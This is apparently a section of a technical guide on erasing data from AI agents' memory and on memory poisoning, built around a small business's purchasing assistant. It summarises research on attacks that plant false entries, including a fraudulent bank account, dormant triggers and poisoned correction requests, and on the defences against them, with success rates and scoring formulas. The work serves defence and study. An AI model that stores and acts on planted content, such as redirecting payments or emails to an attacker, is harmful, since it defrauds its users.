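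Ordinary deletion also leaves text in places that users can't see. Ameur and colleagues gave version 2.2.1 of Mem0 six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, and used Mem0's delete function on every matching memory. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still on the disk because Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. In a run with 60 messages, six secrets were still on the disk after 20 deletions. The history table is useful for auditing, but a user who deletes a memory probably wouldn't expect Mem0 to keep its text.

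### How much else disappears

Counting the whole prompt as parents means that Linera also erases memories that have nothing to do with the forgotten message. If the model wrote a memory from $f$ messages, directly or through earlier summaries, and users forget a random share $p$ of all messages, the memory survives only if none of its $f$ messages is among them. The probability is about

$$(1-p)^f$$

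| Messages behind the memory | Survival when 1% are forgotten | Survival when 10% are forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 66% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% |
| 100 | 37% | under 0.01% |

Ameur and colleagues' measurements were close to this formula's predictions. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory depended on about 180 messages on average. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories, and the formula predicted 77.2%. When the model instead wrote facts from four messages at a time, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 3.8% of the memories.

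The short windows also produced better answers, measured by overlap with the correct answer. Facts from short windows scored 31.8 before users erased any messages and 30.7 after they erased 1% of them, while the session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8. A designer who expects erasure requests therefore has good reason to keep prompts small, at least for models of this size.

Lost memories can be rebuilt from the remaining messages. Rebuilding took 19 minutes and brought the session summaries back to 27.9. But a rebuilt summary is a new text that doesn't show what the assistant had in June. If the driver's notice was in the prompt when the assistant decided on an order, erasing the notice also makes the recorded reasons for that order unreadable. Rebuilding can help the assistant with later orders, but it can't restore that record. To avoid losing it, Mara would need to keep delivery notices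 out of the ordering prompts, which is another reason to separate the two tasks, as the AEPD recommends.

The formula assumes that users erase messages at random. A person who asks for erasure usually wants all the messages about them removed, and those may come from a few conversations. If so, fewer memories would be lost than the formula predicts, unless later summaries built on those conversations.

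Mem0's default settings make the loss severe. Mem0 gives its model the last ten messages each time it writes memories, so every memory written soon after a forgotten message counts as derived from that message. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to Mem0 and repeated the two runs, only 1 of 11 memories survived in the short run and 3 of 130 in the long one.

### What none of these methods can reach

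Linera's proof assumes that each source message is independent of the others, so it doesn't cover a second message in which Mara typed the driver's number herself. A search for the exact digits would find that message, but indirect repetition is harder to find. As Ohrimenko points out, someone who asks a chatbot to forget that they live in Paris may also have told it that they usually run beside the Seine. The provenance graph has no link between the two messages, because the user wrote both.

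Mara also can't erase copies that have left the system, such as the exported history on an auditor's computer and the number that the assistant passed to a courier. She can notify the people who hold them, but she can't verify cryptographically that they have deleted the copies.

If a company used the conversations to train a model, the number may be in the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it responds. Retraining the model without the data would remove it but is expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, but someone may still be able to extract the data afterwards. Mara's log is unlikely to end up in training data unless her provider's terms allow it, so she should check them before the assistant stores anything.

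An agent can also relearn the erased fact. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) treats outside tools, stored memories and model weights as separate routes by which forgotten information can return. Mara's next delivery notice may well contain the same phone number, and the assistant will store it again unless something prevents it. She could keep a list of numbers it must not store, hashed with a secret key. But the EDPB regards such hashes as personal data too, so she would be keeping data about the driver to honour his request. It would be simpler to have the software remove all phone numbers from delivery notices before the assistant reads them.

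## Can poisoned memories be found and removed?

Mara knew what to look for when the driver asked her to erase his phone number. But nobody will tell her that the bank account her assistant stored for Orlo belongs to a fraudster, so she has to find that out herself and then work out what else the assistant took from the same page.

Suppose the assistant read the fraudster's page on August 3, while comparing prices, and stored the false account number and a price list. On August 5 it wrote itself a rule to pay all of Orlo's invoices into that account. It had paid two invoices by August 24, when Mara discovered the fraud.

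### How hostile content gets into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent writes to its memory, all of which an outsider can exploit. The agent may follow a request to remember something without noticing that the request came from a web page rather than its user. It may have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. When its context window is nearly full, it may write a summary that mixes the user's remarks with text from elsewhere. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. A hostile step in the task then becomes part of the procedure, and each later run that finishes without an error seems to confirm that step.

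Mara's assistant stored the false account in the second way. The page made a false claim about a supplier and gave the assistant no instructions. Supplier details are just what a purchasing assistant should remember. The fraudster didn't have to do anything after August 3, and the entry lay unused until an invoice arrived and Mara asked the assistant to pay it. Her request was harmless, but the search found the false account, and nothing in the prompt showed that it came from an unknown page.

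Early research assumed that the attacker could write to an agent's memory or talk to the agent. AgentPoison (2024) planted entries in memory that the agent would retrieve when a request contained a particular trigger. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary conversation with the agent. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue that an outsider usually can't do either, but can send the user an email. In one of their scenarios, an email falsely says that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the user's message to that colleague to the attacker instead. Across 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted messages. On average, a planted memory changed what the agent did about 60% of the time.

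### How often a planted entry affects later work

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each run, they added the text to a single tool result and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Every task started with a fresh context window, so the text could affect later tasks only through memory. The table gives percentages for the 93 series that stayed within one domain, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. The last column shows the share of retrievals of planted content that included entries the memory system had written or rewritten after the first session.

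| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that served the attacker | Retrievals with later copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 40 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 38 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 23 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 22 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 18 |

Four of the five systems nearly always stored the planted text, so most of the differences between them arose after storage. A-MEM searches whole notes about past sessions, and these notes contain the planted text. Graphiti also keeps the full record, but its search returns short facts extracted from that record, which often omit the planted text.

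An attacker can do better by having a model repeatedly rewrite the planted text to suit each memory system. This raised the share of later tasks that served the attacker to between 9% and 46%. Attacks work less often when memory already holds many entries, because the planted text competes with them. In longer, mixed series that began with about 48 earlier conversations in memory, at most 5.3% of later tasks served the attacker, and with Letta none did. Mara's assistant, with months of entries, is closer to this case. That is only partly reassuring, because even one payment to the wrong account would do harm, and with Memora at least one task served the attacker in 45% of these runs.

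Agents that remember more freely are easier to poison. Dash and colleagues tested two agents with the same underlying model, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 34% of cases on average, and 17% of the stored hostile content influenced a later session. The figures for HERMES were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

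HERMES is instructed to save more than OpenClaw is, and it loads its stored memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. The gap was widest for false facts presented as ordinary information, like the account on the fraudster's page. OpenClaw stored 8% of these and HERMES 65%. In many cases, the researchers put the hostile text straight into the prompt, labelled as outside data, so the rates could differ for agents that fetch the text themselves.

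### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses already try to plant memories in ordinary users' AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic that open an assistant with a request already typed in. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different requests that tried to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, across more than a dozen industries. The businesses hid the requests behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Free tools for making such buttons are easy to find.

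Microsoft counted attempts to alter memories, whether or not they succeeded. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in its own assistant, Copilot. A planted recommendation would still be hard for a user to spot, because it contains no obvious falsehood and she may have clicked the button weeks earlier and forgotten.

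Microsoft advises users to look through their stored memories, delete any they don't remember creating, and clear the memory from time to time. The first two steps depend on the user recognising a planted entry, and the third deletes useful memories too.

### Screening entries before the agent stores them

Keeping hostile entries out would be better than removing them later. Dash and colleagues tried four existing defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. It raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve the result, presumably because an entry with a false bank account contains no suspicious wording to detect.

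*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also tested defences designed for memory. Its 1,227 cases cover single harmful entries, groups of entries that look harmless individually but together mislead the agent, and dormant entries that matter only in a particular situation. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the poisoned memory produced the attacker's answer, averaged over ten models.

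| Defence | Single entry | Entries that combine | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| A model judges each entry before storing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Search favours reliable sources | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Screening entries as they are written works well against attacks that rely on a single entry. It works less well against other attacks because a filter that checks one entry at a time can't account for how the agent will later combine or apply it. None of the defences in the table reduced accuracy much when there was no poisoning; it stayed between 93% and 95%.

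A consistency check might have blocked the false account because it conflicts with the one Mara had on file, but it could also block a real change of bank.

Scoring each entry by how dangerous it looks can fail for a different reason. The middle version of a filter by Torres and colleagues asks a model to rate four things from 0 to 1: the entry's usefulness $u$, its reliability $r$, how identifiable its origin is ($o$), and its type $t$, where an instruction counts as 1 and contact details as 0.1. It then computes

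$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

and stores the entry if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$. Suppose the fraudster emails his account number and the model treats it as contact details. It might rate the entry as essential ($u = 1$), unreliable ($r = 0$) and from an untrusted sender ($o = 0.2$). Then $U = 0.6$ and $V = 0.08$, and the filter stores it. The formula treats instructions as the main danger, but for a purchasing assistant a plain fact can be just as dangerous. The strictest version would have a better chance, because it also asks whether an entry contradicts other memories or could cause harm. Torres and colleagues report that their defences greatly reduced successful attacks at little cost to the agent's usefulness.

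Some hostile entries will get through any of these filters. Gao and colleagues also tested whether an agent recovers after they are removed. When they took the planted entries out of the retrieved text and changed nothing else, between 89% and 96% of the poisoned answers became correct, depending on the type of attack. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which entries to remove because they had planted them.

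### Deleting the entry or rolling back

Mara has four main ways to clean up the assistant's memory. Suppose that on August 12, between the fraud and its discovery, she told the assistant that another supplier, Brandt, is closed on Fridays.

| Method | False account | Rule to pay Orlo there | Price list from the page | Brandt's closing day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | Gone | Stays | Stays | Stays |
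| Roll back to August 2 | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Withdraw everything derived from the page | Out of use | Out of use, if the links are complete | Out of use | Stays |
| Lower the rank of suspicious entries | Rarely retrieved, if the software suspects it | Depends on whether it looks suspicious | Probably stays in use | Stays, unless the software wrongly suspects it |

Deleting the false account leaves the rule of August 5 in place, and that rule may contain the same number. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can reintroduce poison after an apparent cleanup. A running session can also keep it in a plan or summary, so Mara should restart the assistant as well.

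According to the last column of the MemoryDojo table, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained planted content included at least one later poisoned entry, so deleting only the originals at that point would have left poisoned content in memory. With the rewritten attack texts, the range was 37% to 63%. Mara will have fewer copies to remove if she acts sooner. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together can also make a malicious instruction look like established practice.

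A user shouldn't rely on an agent's claim that it has deleted something. *MemSecBench* (2026), a test of poisoning and repair, compares the contents of memory before and after, and disregards the agent's claims and delete commands. To pass, the agent must have removed the hostile content and kept the harmless memories that were already there.

Rolling back to August 2 also removes the later copies, as long as August 2 was before the attack. But it removes three weeks of legitimate memories too, including any corrections Mara made in that time. The longer the attack goes unnoticed, the more legitimate memories a rollback removes, which is a problem with dormant entries because they may sit in memory for months. After the rollback, the assistant may read the fraudster's page again and store the account a second time, unless Mara blocks the page.

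*PurgeBench*, a test that *memorywire* (2026) describes, takes both kinds of failure into account. It plants 30 hostile entries in a memory store, applies a recovery method and computes

$$RC = \frac{2EU}{E+U} \times R$$

where $E$ measures how much of the poison is gone, $U$ how much useful memory remains, and $R$ how well the store resists the poison's return. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does wiping the store. A method that removed all the poison but kept only half of the useful memory would score 0.67, provided nothing came back. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false statements. Records of where each entry came from were the most effective means of recovery in the test, which *memorywire*'s own developers built.

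### Withdrawing what came from the page

With such records, the software can withdraw the page and everything derived from it while keeping what Mara said about Brandt. The methods for repairing conclusions after a correction apply here too, but the attacker may try to break the links. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a rollback should cover all the discovered descendants that need repair, not only the entry first reported. Undiscovered descendants will survive the rollback. Ding and colleagues add that an agent that compresses its memories into summaries without recording their sources has already destroyed the links needed to trace them.

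*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory that makes this trail hard to forge. Whoever writes an entry signs it cryptographically, and a Merkle tree covers all the entries. The signatures stop strangers from inserting entries directly, but they don't help with the rule of August 5, because the assistant wrote and signed that rule itself.

The system therefore also keeps a provenance graph. Each link from a parent $p$ to a derived memory $c$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced it. Each entry has a distrust level from 0, for trusted sources, to 3, for outside ones. A derived memory takes the highest level among its parents whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

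$$\text{level}(c) = \max_{p\,:\;w(p,c) > \tau} \text{level}(p)$$

The fraudster's page has level 3, so if the links are strong, the false account and the payment rule do too. The assistant can still read these entries and use them to answer questions. But when it proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment, a separate program checks where the recipient and the amount came from. The program can refuse the payment, ask Mara, or replace the fraudster's account with the one on a trusted bill.

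Ouyang and Hou compared defenses on three scripted attacks and four harmless uses of memory. Signatures alone stopped one attack and allowed all the harmless uses. Withholding all stored memories stopped every attack but also blocked every harmless use. MemLineage stopped every attack and allowed every harmless use. In 13 harder cases, the agent had a legitimate task but its prompt also contained untrusted text. MemLineage blocked the attacker's values in all 13 and completed the intended action in nine. A simpler rule that refused any sensitive action when untrusted text was present completed none.

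They also ran six banking tests with a live model told to trust its tools' output. The attacker received the money in all six tests without a defence, and in none with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six original tasks when the program only refused bad payments, and four when it could replace the recipient. But the trusted bills came from the test's own answer data, so Mara would need a real trusted source, such as an invoice from Orlo whose origin her software can verify.

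The method depends on complete links. By default, an entry with no strong link to any parent counts as trusted, so if the assistant summarises the page without recording it as a source, the summary is trusted. Distrust can also fade over a long chain of summaries. Suppose a model rates the first link at 0.9 and each later one at 70% of the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, which is too weak to pass on distrust if the threshold is 0.3.

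A stricter setting blocks any sensitive action based on an entry without a recorded parent. This closes the first gap but also blocks one of the four harmless uses, in which the user had told the agent to send an email later. For payments, Mara would probably accept having to confirm such instructions.

MemLineage prevents the assistant from paying into the false account but leaves the account in memory, so the assistant could still give the number to somebody who asks for Orlo's bank details. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a system for groups of agents, uses a similar check, ranks anything derived from a poisoned source lower in searches, and keeps the links for auditors.

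### Lowering the rank of suspicious entries

All these methods start from a known source. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a system that tries to repair a memory when nobody knows which entries are bad. DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning for searches, and scores how stable the entry remains. Earlier studies found that poisoned entries tend to be unusually fragile, so DREAM flags an entry as suspicious if its score is well below average.

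DREAM deletes nothing. Each entry has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the search multiplies the entry's similarity to the question by this weight. In each round of checking, the weight of a suspicious entry shrinks:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w\,e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + k s)(1 - c)$$

Here $s$ is the entry's accumulated suspicion score and $c$ is its usefulness in past tasks, both between 0 and 1. With the settings that worked best in one test ($\lambda_0 = 0.4$, $k = 10$), an entry with full suspicion and no record of usefulness loses about 99% of its weight in one round.

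The results are strong. The table compares DREAM with A-MemGuard, the best of the four other defences in these two tests. The agent tested uses GPT-5.4 mini to answer questions about hospital records.

| Attack | Measure (%) | No defence | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Attacks that succeeded | 100.0 | 65.2 | 2.1 |
| AgentPoison | Correct answers to harmless questions | 70.8 | 73.9 | 85.0 |
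| MINJA | Attacks that succeeded | 90.7 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| MINJA | Correct answers to harmless questions | 69.5 | 58.3 | 77.0 |

On a set of general-knowledge questions with the same model, 12% of MINJA attacks still succeeded against DREAM, while a model that audited the memories stopped all of them.

Answers to harmless questions became more accurate, so the repair didn't visibly harm useful memory. But average accuracy can rise even if some useful entries are lost. Under DREAM's rules as written, an entry that looks stable but hasn't proved useful also shrinks. With the settings above, it shrinks by about a third each round, so Mara's note about a supplier she uses once a year could fade.

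DREAM also seems unlikely to catch the fraudster's account. Its stability score comes entirely from the embeddings, which don't show where an entry came from or whether it is true. AgentPoison's entries are unusual because the attacker tuned them for retrieval, but an entry with a false account number, worded like every other supplier's, might look stable. If the assistant counts each completed payment as a success, the false entry could even gain a record of usefulness.

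Liu and colleagues also assume that only a small share of entries are malicious, since the system compares each entry with the average. Lowering a suspicious entry's rank is best as a temporary measure, for example while Mara checks it, because the assistant can easily restore its weight if the suspicion was wrong.

Slightly lowering an entry's search rank may achieve very little. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a search that favoured reliable sources cut the success rate of multi-entry attacks from 51.7% to 17.0% but hardly affected single-entry attacks. A multi-entry attack fails if the search misses one of its parts, but the search can still return a single entry that closely matches the question, despite its lower rank.

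### What the log adds to an investigation, and what it keeps

On August 24, Mara can search the log for the account number and find the page where it first appeared, on August 3. From that date, she can tell which snapshots are clean. She can follow the links to the payment rule and the two payments, and search for the page's address to find the price list. She should also search for the account number elsewhere, in case the assistant copied it without recording a link. Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's origin, so that software can later demote or quarantine everything from a bad source.

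The same log still contains the fraudster's page. The page does no harm while it stays out of the assistant's prompts, and Graphiti's low retrieval rate in MemoryDojo shows the benefit of searching something other than the full record. But the page can come back if the assistant searches the whole store, or if a new model builds new memories from the log.

Rebuilding is risky because the software reads the August 3 page long before the August 24 entry that withdraws it. If a model writes new summaries along the way, it may copy the false account into several of them before it reaches the withdrawal. The software should therefore collect all the withdrawals before it starts and skip the withdrawn sources. A model that Mara uses to investigate the fraud also has to read the hostile text, so it shouldn't be able to make payments or write to the assistant's memory.

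The safest option is to quarantine the page. Mara's software can move the text out of the log into encrypted storage that the assistant can't open, leaving a cryptographic commitment in its place. An investigator with the key can read the page and prove that nobody has changed it. Mara can destroy the page when her claim against the fraudster is over. As with erasure, she has to plan for this in advance.

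### Attacks through the correction mechanism

Each of these tools for removing false memories can also remove true ones. If the assistant accepts the false change of address emailed to it in the study by Torres and colleagues, the software marks the true address as superseded and may keep it out of future prompts. An attacker could also report that a reliable source is fraudulent, hoping the assistant will withdraw everything it learned from that source.

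The attacker might even benefit from having his page discovered. If the software records everything in the prompt as a parent of each new memory, a hostile page that appears in many prompts becomes a parent of many conclusions that didn't depend on it. When Mara withdraws the page and all its descendants, she loses those conclusions too.

An append-only log limits the damage because a correction doesn't destroy the old text. In MemLineage, a deletion adds a signed entry that names the deleted memory and gives the reason, and the original stays in the log. Ouyang and Hou chose this design so that nobody can quietly delete inconvenient entries. Mara can review recent deletions and reverse any that were wrong. But the signature doesn't prove that a deletion was justified. If someone uses an email to trick the assistant into deleting Orlo's true account, the deletion will still have a valid signature.

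Corrections therefore need the same check as payments. Before the assistant replaces or withdraws an entry, the software should compare the source of the correction with the source of the entry. A web page shouldn't be able to overrule an account number that Mara confirmed herself. If the page might be right, the assistant can mark the account as contested, stop paying into it and ask her. This lets an attacker delay a payment, which is much less serious than redirecting it.

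Erasure needs the strictest check because Mara can't undo it. Someone pretending to be the driver could ask her to erase the record of a delivery he wants to deny. The GDPR allows her to ask for more information if she has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. While she waits, she can hide the entry from the assistant and restore it if the request turns out to be false.
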